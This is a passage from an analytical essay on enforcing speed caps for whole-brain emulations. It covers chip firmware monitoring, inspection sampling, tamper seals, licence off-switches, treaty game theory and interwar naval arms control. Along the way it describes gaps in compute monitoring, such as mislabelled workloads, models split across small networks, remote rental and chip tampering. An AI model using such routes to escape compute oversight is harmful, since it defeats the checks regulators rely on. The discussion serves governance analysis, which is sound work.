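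The last stage has a precedent in a product on general sale. As Shavit mentions, Nvidia once used firmware to limit how fast some of its GPUs could mine cryptocurrency. Miners eventually found ways round the limit.

### Slowing the links between chips

Limits on connections could restrain an emulation without anyone recognising or registering it. Suppose an operator has to split a brain between two clusters of chips. Let d be the shortest time, in simulated seconds, that a nerve signal takes to get from one part to the other, and let L be the calendar time that a message takes between the clusters. Neither part can get more than d ahead of the last news from the other, so

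$$r\le\frac{d}{L}.$$

If d is one step of 0.1 milliseconds and the chips hold back every outgoing message for 10 microseconds, the emulation can't exceed 10×. But a real synapse usually takes about half a millisecond to pass on a signal, and a program that took advantage of this longer delay could reach 50×. A cautious regulator would therefore require the chips to hold messages back for 50 microseconds, to keep the limit at 10×. The operator could let each cluster guess the incoming spikes instead of waiting for them, and redo the work after a wrong guess, but with billions of neurons there would be wrong guesses in every step.

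Fixed-set proposals mostly limit bandwidth, which would work less well for limiting an emulation's speed. Suppose the brain runs on 20 clusters of 1,000 chips, its neurons fire once a second on average, and each cluster sends every spike to all the others as an eight-byte message. Each chip then sends about 0.65 gigabytes a second to other clusters at 1×, and 6.5 at 10×. A typical H100 can send 50 gigabytes a second. To stop a 10× emulation, the regulator would have to cut the bandwidth between clusters to below about an eighth of its normal capacity, or lower still if most spikes stay within their own cluster.

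A compulsory delay would slow any program that sends frequent small messages, such as some weather models, but would probably do less harm to AI training that sends large batches less often. It would work only while an emulated brain is too big to fit on one cluster. The limit on cluster size would therefore have to stay well below 20,000 chips, and regulators would have to lower it as each chip gained memory. Lawful emulations would need an exemption from the delay, and enforcing their speed limit would then depend on the step counter.

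### What chips cannot see

A step counter works only on registered software. An operator who wants to break the cap would presumably leave the emulation unregistered and describe it as something else. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training an AI model or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring until somebody solves this problem.

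Emulations have a recognisable pattern, in which a very large memory changes in tiny steps and the chips constantly exchange short messages. But a neuroscientist's simulation of 86 billion generic neurons, which would not be a copy of anybody, would look much the same. If engineers disagree about which of two such programs is a person, they won't be able to settle it with a guarantee processor.

The alternative is to require approval for every program. Operators of large clusters would have to show that they ran only registered programs and account for all their computing capacity, so a hidden emulation would appear as unexplained work. This would burden thousands of businesses and laboratories to catch a few offenders. Petrie and colleagues suggest lightening the burden by having authorities sign common programs as safe, so that chips always run them.

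A chip's records cover only that chip, so they wouldn't include copies running at other sites. A network link of 100 gigabits per second could carry a two-petabyte brain to another country in about 44 hours. FlexHEGs could encrypt the brain so that only other approved chips could run it, as Petrie and colleagues propose for AI models. This would also protect emulated people, because a thief couldn't run the stolen file. Encryption doesn't help once a copy exists outside the system, and anyone who keeps the original scan can make one.

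Knowing where a chip is also leaves a gap, because it doesn't reveal who is using it. The United States made rules on renting chips remotely, which took effect on 19 November 2026, because Chinese companies could use restricted chips in other countries without importing any. The city's finance official could likewise run on chips in a country with no speed cap and work remotely.

Operators can also divide a system so that no part of it looks large. Petrie and colleagues discuss AI models made of several smaller networks that barely communicate, so each network looks like a complete system judging by the activity on its own chips. An emulated brain is harder to divide because its parts constantly exchange spikes, but a team of distilled models would be easy to split up.

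### When counting chips is enough

On present hardware, a regulator could enforce a 10× cap without relying on the chips themselves. The 20,000-chip machine can reach perhaps 5×, so an inspector who counts the chips and traces the cables can confirm that it can't exceed the cap, whatever software it runs. Going above 10× would take more than 200,000 linked H100s, which would draw 140 megawatts before cooling, enough for the electricity company to notice.

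*Rehman* criticizes the Chip Security Act for providing for periodic rather than random inspections, which gives owners time to move chips. 20,000 chips fill about 2,500 servers weighing some 300 tonnes, so nobody will move them overnight. But if the machine can run an emulation faster than 10×, the operator only has to slow it down before the inspector arrives, so inspectors need records of how fast it ran on other days.

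Shavit's method would supply them. A chip's firmware saves a copy of part of its memory at random moments and stores the hash, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. His formula gives the size of the sample. For a job that runs continuously on k of the world's C chips, with f snapshots per chip each day and inspections every T days, it becomes

$$s\ge\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\left(1-\frac{k}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)},$$

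where s is the number of chips to inspect in each period and p is the chance of catching the job. The table uses Shavit's figures of one snapshot every ten days, a 30-day period, a 90 per cent chance of detection and 1,000 chips a year for each inspector. It assumes 40 million chips worldwide, a rough projection for the end of 2026 that converts other chips into equivalent H100s.

| Running continuously | Chips | Power for the chips | Chips inspected per year | Inspectors |
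|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation at about 10× | 200,000 | 140 megawatts | 5,900 | 6 |
| Emulation at up to about 5× | 20,000 | 14 megawatts | 59,000 | 59 |
| Distilled model needing 1/300 of the computing | 67 | 47 kilowatts | 18 million | 18,000 |

Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could watch for the largest training runs worldwide, and compared this with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. A similar agency could easily look for full emulations if it had a complete register of chips. It could not look for distilled models, because that would take dozens of times as many inspectors and the models might use no more electricity than forty homes. Many older chips also lack the security features needed for trustworthy logs.

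Counting chips would stop being enough for full emulations too if somebody built the dedicated machines discussed earlier, with a circuit for every neuron. A machine capable of 2,000× might lawfully run at 10×, and its size and wiring would not show how fast it was actually running. The only real evidence would then be the count of simulated time, which would have to come from hardware that the operator could not tamper with.

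### Can the owner be kept out?

That is the least certain part. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. CNAS similarly says that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A regulator also has to trust whoever writes the firmware and makes the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of checking that nobody has interfered with a chip during design or production, and finds that no single technique protects it well enough.

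Proponents mostly respond by suggesting more layers of protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, all checking for authorisation separately, so that an attacker can't succeed by defeating one. CNAS would start with seals that reveal tampering and occasional inspections to check them, then work towards enclosures that prevent tampering.

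Seals are especially useful against emulations, because all the chips running an emulated brain go through simulated time together. Any chip that hadn't been tampered with would record the true speed, so the operator has to tamper with every one. If a site has 100,000 chips and the operator has tampered with the 20,000 that run an emulation, an inspector who opens eleven at random has a more than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A software flaw would be worse, since an attacker could use it on every chip at once and leave nothing for an inspector to find.

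The proposed response to tampering would harm an emulated person much more than an AI model. If somebody disturbs the enclosure, a flexHEG wipes its secrets and can also destroy the chip. Each of the 20,000 chips holds more than four million of the emulated person's neurons. If one enclosure in 10,000 were triggered by accident each year, an invented but modest rate, she would lose the neurons on one chip about twice a year and have to restart from a backup. A law requiring such enclosures would also have to require frequent backups, encrypted so that nobody could use them to make illegal copies.

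Monitoring also threatens her privacy. Shavit's snapshots of chip memory would be fragments of her brain. A hash reveals nothing, but his method requires owners to prove where a snapshot came from, partly by recomputing what led up to it. Recomputing an emulation would make her live through the same moments again, possibly under observation. Even a record of her speed could reveal something about her brain activity, since an emulation on shared hardware may slow down when more of her neurons are active. Petrie and colleagues would have the chips process the details and release only the conclusion, which here could be a signed statement that she had stayed below 10× all month. But they concede that early versions would probably need physical inspections and a register of owners.

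### An off switch over persons

If a chip needs a current licence to run, whoever issues the licence can stop the emulated people running on it. A government that issued the licences could pause an emulated politician who campaigned against it by letting the licence for the 20,000 chips she runs on expire. It wouldn't need to arrest her or find out which building she is in, and it might be a long time before anyone else could restart her.

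Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have significant potential for abuse. Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve any rule. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* similarly mentions systems in which several parties must consent before a chip runs.

Sharing the licensing power among several governments can make things worse for emulated people. If an emulated person's licence needs signatures from all five governments in a group, any one of them can stop her by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough, all five have to refuse. Petrie and colleagues list both arrangements, and a speed law could combine them. One signature would be enough to keep her running at 1×, but she would need all five to go above 10×. The thousands of security blocks would not help her, since they only make the switch harder to defeat.

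Another safeguard would let a chip fall back on a minimal set of permissions when its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights". They suggest that it could let small clusters run anything, which wouldn't help somebody who needs 20,000 chips, or permanently allow certain approved programs. If these included registered emulation software running at 1×, an expired licence would slow an emulated person to human speed without stopping her, much like the minimum speed that Sandberg's argument about human rights supports. But nobody could reliably force owners to update these permissions, so a mistake in the registered program's simulated clock might remain a loophole for as long as the chips lasted.

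In the safest version, the chips would only report, with no switch, and courts would deal with operators who broke the cap. Petrie and colleagues argue that reporting gives states no new coercive power. A government can already cut off a data centre's electricity, but only openly, within its own territory, and to everyone in the building. A licence would let it stop one person in another country. Reporting alone might fail against an operator who doesn't fear punishment, and a very fast emulation could finish what she was doing before a court responded.

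A binding commitment falls between these options, in that the owner sets a limit on the chips for a fixed period and can't remove it early. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say the guarantee processor can be used to make verifiable claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. An operator could commit a machine to 10× for a year, and anyone could check that the commitment was in force. No outsider would gain the power to stop the people running on the machine. But the owner might not be the person whose speed the chips limit, so whether that person had agreed would still be a legal question.

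## Would limits survive competition between states or factions?

A government asked to hold all its emulations to 10× will want to know how fast its rivals are running theirs. If they also keep to 10×, everyone avoids a race to run them faster. If they secretly run at 100×, the government has slowed its own negotiators, planners and weapons designers and gained nothing.

Rival states could break a treaty in secret. Firms could legally avoid a strict cap by moving to a country with a looser one. A faction inside a government could break its country's cap and, if the extra speed brought it to power, repeal the law.

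### What a cheat would gain

Between states, the situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each month, two governments separately decide whether to obey the cap. Each government does best if it alone breaks the cap, second best if both obey, third best if both break it, and worst if it alone obeys. In any single month, a government does better by breaking the cap whatever the other does, so both break it, although both would have preferred that both obey. Repetition can sustain the agreement, because a government that cheats this month may face a rival that ignores the cap later.

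Suppose each government obeys until it discovers cheating, then ignores the cap for good. If discovery takes k months, the cheat receives T for k months and P in every month after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ge\frac{T(1-\delta^k)+P\,\delta^k}{1-\delta},\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad\delta^k\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

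With invented payoffs of 10 for T, 6 for R and 2 for P, the right-hand side is 0.5. The agreement then holds if cheating is detected within 13 months when δ is 0.95, or within three months when δ is 0.8. A government may have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doesn't expect to be in power when the consequences arrive.

A cheat keeps the benefit of its extra thinking after it is caught, although the formula assumes that it returns to even terms with its rival. If a cap holds everyone else to 1×, an emulation that runs at speed ratio r for d days before discovery gains (r − 1) × d simulated days. Over 90 days, the gain is 360 days at 5× and about 24 years at 100×. Under a 10× cap, a cheat running at 100× for the same period would still gain 22 years on rivals who ran at the legal limit.

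Let this lead be worth g a month to the cheat from then on. After discovery it receives P + g instead of P, and the condition becomes

$$\delta^k\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P-g}.$$

| Weight on next month (δ) | Longest tolerable delay in discovery, with no lasting lead | With a lasting lead worth 2 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 months | 40 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 0.80 | 3 months | 1 month |

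If the lead were worth 4 a month or more, the cheat would do at least as well after being caught as it had by obeying, so even monthly inspections that never missed anything wouldn't deter it.

The value of a lead depends on the work. If every simulated year of thought needs a calendar month of tests, as in the earlier example of the careful leader, 90 days at 100× yields a lead of about 2.4 years instead of 24. The lead also stops growing once the rival reaches 100×. After another calendar year with both at that speed, the cheat has lived about 125 simulated years since the cheating began and the rival about 100. That may be close enough to even, unless the cheat used its lead to disarm the rival first. Present hardware might manage 5×, which would limit the lead from 90 days to about a year.

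### Pressure from fast minds and loyal copies

Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, gives reasons to think T would be high. An emulation gains more by out-thinking the other side when more depends on a negotiation or argument, so he expects leaders to run faster than their subordinates. He also thinks a large organisation might give its top thousand management jobs to a single very fast emulation. She would suit each job less well than a specialist, but she wouldn't have to coordinate with 999 other managers. If each job is full-time at human speed, she would need to run at 1,000×, and a 10× cap would limit her to ten jobs.

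The advantages of speed in negotiation and in coordination would affect a treaty differently. When both sides of a negotiation double their speed, neither gains on the other, so they lose little under a shared cap and have a reason to want one. But better coordination makes a firm more productive whatever its rivals do, so a country that obeyed the cap would give up real output, and its firms would object.

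Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the strongest competitors to be groups of copies. He calls such a group a superorganism if its members are ready to accept deletion to serve the group's aims. It can start each short job with a new copy of the same well-rested mind. It can train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learns best and delete the others. It can also rely on its members' loyalty, because they start with the same values and it replaces them before experience changes those values.

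A government could forbid all this at home, but Shulman doubts the ban would last. He thinks emulations might let an economy double every few weeks. If a restricted economy doubles every eight weeks and an unrestricted one every four, and they start at the same size, the unrestricted one will be about 90 times larger after a year. The restricted country would then have to drop its rules or accept whatever the other country wanted. In Shulman's view, only some form of global governance could prevent this.

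Shulman's argument counts more against limits on copying than against a speed cap. None of the practices on his list requires anyone to run faster than 1×, so a country could obey the cap and still have much of this growth. But superorganisms would make a speed cap harder to enforce. A secret 100× project staffed by copies chosen for their loyalty probably wouldn't produce a whistleblower, as one staffed by ordinary people might, so it would take longer to discover. Threats would also work less well. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion and replace the dead as it built new hardware.

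Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that loyalty on this scale would be expensive. Values are shared more closely within a brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or a firm than across a nation. Copies who do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the benefits more cheaply. If he is right, a country of emulations would contain many groups with different interests. Secrets would then leak more often, but the country's government would also find it harder to agree on a treaty.

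In a 2013 study summarised by 80,000 Hours, Eth and colleagues thought people would most likely use emulation for moderately cooperative ends. But they also considered the choice between a cooperative and a competitive culture one of the two greatest uncertainties, so their forecast is only mildly reassuring.

All of this assumes that a government knows who is using its computers. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. A thief who wanted a fast mind would have to take over most of a data centre, because messages between scattered computers take too long. If the computers were spread across a continent, a message delay of 10 milliseconds would limit a brain to about a twentieth of human speed, according to the earlier formula for linked clusters.

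If a criminal group ran an emulation at 100× in somebody else's data centre, inspectors would find the violation in a country whose government had obeyed the treaty, and a rival state might abandon the cap over something neither government had done. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation openly because they think this is safer if the computers are secure. Openness would also let each side check the simulated clock in the other's software.

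### What the naval treaties limited

The great powers faced a similar problem with warships after the First World War. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), the British Admiralty had found that it could not afford to continue the naval race and could not safely drop out while others continued.

The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the strength of the American, British, Japanese, French and Italian fleets in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. A new battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches. These limits and the London treaty of 1930 held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

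Competition moved to the ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* lists these as cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies began building cruisers of that size. The U.S. Naval Institute complained that the conference had created a type of ship that no navy could then afford to be without, though European navies' experience of war gave them no reason to want it. A 10× cap might likewise make 10× the speed that every government felt it had to match.

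Negotiators at Geneva tried to limit cruisers in 1927 and failed. The London treaty limited them three years later, allowing 18 heavy cruisers to the United States, 15 to Britain and 12 to Japan, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The treaty also capped the total tonnage of light cruisers, which it defined by their smaller guns. A light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons, so navies next built very large light cruisers. Japan built up to its allowance in every restricted class and spent money on weapons outside the treaty, including 14 naval air groups.

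Under a speed treaty, governments would probably spend more on copies and distilled models instead of speed. The treaty would still have some value. Each naval treaty left some kind of competition open, yet governments spent less on large warships for over a decade. If the main danger is a leader who can do thirty years of planning between elections, capping speed may be worthwhile even if every government then hires ten times as many slow advisers.

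The naval treaties also limited the ships themselves, which took years to build, so a rival had time to notice and respond. But the operator of a machine that can run at 100× could break a 10× cap in a moment by changing a setting. A treaty would be more robust if it limited the machines, because a cheat would then have to build new hardware first. It could, for example, restrict how many chips an owner may link closely together and ban hardware with a separate circuit for every neuron.

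### Inspecting a rival's minds

Governments rarely agree to arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because an arms race costs both sides money, and a deal that preserved the same balance of power would leave both better off. They argue that states are deterred by the risks of inspection, not only by the fear of secret cheating. A state could prove that it was obeying by letting in the other side's inspectors, but they would also see things that would help them win a war, which would leave the inspected state less secure.

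Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs c and succeeds with probability λ, and the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapons, V is what it can expect if the deal collapses, and G is the total benefit that the deal creates for both sides. With δ as before, a deal without inspections is possible when

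$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,G\ge\delta\lambda(W-V)-c.$$

The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for obedience, multiplied by the chance that a cheater would lose it. The right-hand side is what the cheater expects to gain. If extra speed helps a laboratory finish a weapon sooner, λ rises, and τ generally has to rise too.

Where spying alone can't make τ high enough, the state has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would make a deal possible however great the temptation to cheat. If inspections do reveal military secrets, the inspected state can safely accept only so much inspection, and no deal is possible when the other side needs more.

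This explains the interwar record quite well. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and the Admiralty saw no need for inspections because no one could seriously doubt how many a country had. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription gave a country a large reserve of soldiers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

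Other governments could hardly miss a building that uses as much electricity as fast emulation would, but they couldn't tell from outside whether it was running a person or an ordinary AI model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit a weapon without losing the civilian uses of the same technology. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been easy to spot, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A ban on all computing clusters above a certain size would have the same advantage and drawback.

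Inspections of emulations could also reveal unusually valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because openness endangered Saddam Hussein himself. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that handled his personal security, because that office had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. If a head of state is an emulation, the chips that inspectors want to examine contain her memories, war plans and opinions of her allies, and anyone who copied that data could run the copy and question it.

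Negotiators have sometimes found ways to reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited visits. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The equivalent for emulations is the chips' signed statement, described earlier, that nobody had exceeded 10×.

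Even speed records could reveal too much if they were detailed. If every emulated officer on a general staff went from 1× to 10× on the same night, a rival would suspect an attack was coming. Monthly averages would hide such a jump, but also short bursts of cheating. Publishing progress can also do harm. Sandberg cites a model of a race to build AI in which teams take greater risks when they know how far along the others are.

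Shulman suggests using emulations as the inspectors. Each country would contribute copies of people it trusts to a single team. Any copy could raise the alarm, but only in public messages too short to contain a hidden code. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any military secrets it had seen. This answers Coe and Vaynman's objection, because the inspectors could look at everything but take away only the verdict. However, it needs computers that neither country can tamper with and people willing to have their memories erased repeatedly.

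The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for nearly 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. But archives show that officials worried about this problem in Britain in the 1930s and in Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

### Firms that can move

A company that wants faster emulations can house them in a country that allows them, and its customers can stay where they are. A signal through optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to reach a data centre 5,000 kilometres away and come back. To a mind running at 100×, that is a five-second wait, which would be tiresome in conversation but would hardly matter when drawing up a ten-year plan.

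The host country would collect the taxes and fees, while much of the danger would fall on people elsewhere. Small states might find that attractive, since they have little chance of winning a race between great powers and little to lose from one. No country has set a speed limit, so there is no direct evidence of how many firms would leave. Shulman's prediction that countries would abandon their rules is theoretical, and the advantage he describes comes mainly from copying.

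Shipping shows both the problem and a partial remedy. Owners have long registered ships in Panama or Liberia, often to get lower taxes and lighter rules, even if the ships seldom go there. Other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. A country with a speed cap could similarly refuse to let an emulation negotiate, manage a company or hold public office within its borders unless her chips certified her speed, wherever the chips were. This could work quite well for a large country, because few firms would give up its market. But an executive could still take private advice from a fast mind abroad and present it as her own.

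Competition between rule-makers also doesn't always favour speed. Some of the American stock exchanges that had objected to IEX's delay were soon planning delays of their own, presumably because some traders prefer a market where the fastest can't take advantage of them. Anyone signing a contract with an emulation might likewise prefer one from a country that caps their speed.

### Factions within one government

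The repeated game assumes that a cheat can be punished in later months, but a faction may need to be ahead for only a week. Suppose the city's finance official breaks her 10× cap just after the committee's Monday meeting and runs at 100×. She has 700 simulated days before the next meeting. If she can use them to gain control of the payment system and the inspectors, nobody will be able to punish her.

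Sandberg describes the same problem in empires, which lose a province if rebels can entrench themselves before troops arrive from the capital. The problem gets worse if computing speeds up but communication does not, because the faster parts of an organisation can act before the centre notices and gain a reason to break away. If the head office takes two days to respond, a department running at 100× has 200 simulated days to prepare.

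But a faction is easier to monitor than a foreign power. Its rivals work in the same buildings and see the same electricity bills, and they have a strong motive to report violations. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier for foreigners to monitor, and a free press and independent courts should help domestic opponents at least as much. Opponents would need the speed records, which the governing party might want to withhold, so a law could require the chips to send every report to all the main parties at once.

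A treaty could help here, because a secret 100× run at home would also break the country's promise to its neighbours, and their inspectors might find it first. But factions at home also decide whether a treaty lasts. Japanese navy officers who supported the Washington limits formed an informal Treaty Faction. Japan gave up the limits after their opponents became dominant in the 1930s.

### The case that no treaty would last

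Pessimists can point to what happened in AI in 2026, when restraint was mostly voluntary. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators are the part of the plan that slows a company least. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models that month, but in response to the behaviour of its own agents, not under an agreement with a competitor.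 The United States and China also announced a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. The day after that announcement, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that no meaningful agreement is possible between the United States, which wants to preserve the existing order, and China and Russia, which want to overturn it. Recent history gives his argument some support. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, a nuclear weapons treaty. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists three earlier treaties that had already been abandoned, including the one on intermediate-range missiles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds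 that verification methods hardly matter until both sides are willing, at least in principle, to make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman's model provides a possible answer to Trachtenberg. If monitoring is good enough, an agreement doesn't depend on trust or on what the other side ultimately wants, because cheating would bring an immediate response. Russia's withdrawal shows that monitoring lasts only while both sides permit it. But a government that openly expels inspectors gains much less than one that cheats in secret, since its rival can speed up the same day.

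A few allied countries control the supply of the most advanced chips, so they could refuse to sell to anyone who broke the cap. That would make cheating more expensive without requiring the cheater's consent. It wouldn't affect chips already delivered or a rival that could make its own, and someone would still have to restrain the suppliers. If the suppliers kept the fastest machines for themselves, other countries would see the cap as a way to hold them back and would have little reason to obey it.

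A cap could also include a clause ending it if a rival broke it or refused to join. The second London naval treaty, in 1936, limited battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan or Italy had not agreed by April 1937. Japan didn't agree, so the limit rose. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns, but Britain had not felt able to wait and had already committed to 14-inch guns. Such a clause protects a country only if the country can still respond when the clause takes effect.

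For emulations, a treaty clause could let the injured side run at the cheat's speed for the same number of days. If one country ran at 100× for 90 days, the other could do the same and recover all 22 years. But it would need a machine capable of 100×, and if both sides kept such machines in reserve, either could break the cap immediately. If the treaty banned the machines instead, the injured side would have to build one before it could start catching up.

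The most hopeful reply is that biological leaders on both sides might fear their own fast officials as much as their rival's. In the example above, a government received 10 a month if it broke the cap alone and 6 if both sides obeyed. If leaders count the risk of losing control to their own emulations as a loss of 5 a month, breaking the cap alone yields only 5, which is less than 6, so neither side wants to break it first. Even a government that hopes to overturn the international order may want to preserve the order at home. This reason for restraint would disappear once the leaders were emulations themselves, so biological governments would do better to negotiate a treaty before any of them had a fast emulation in office.
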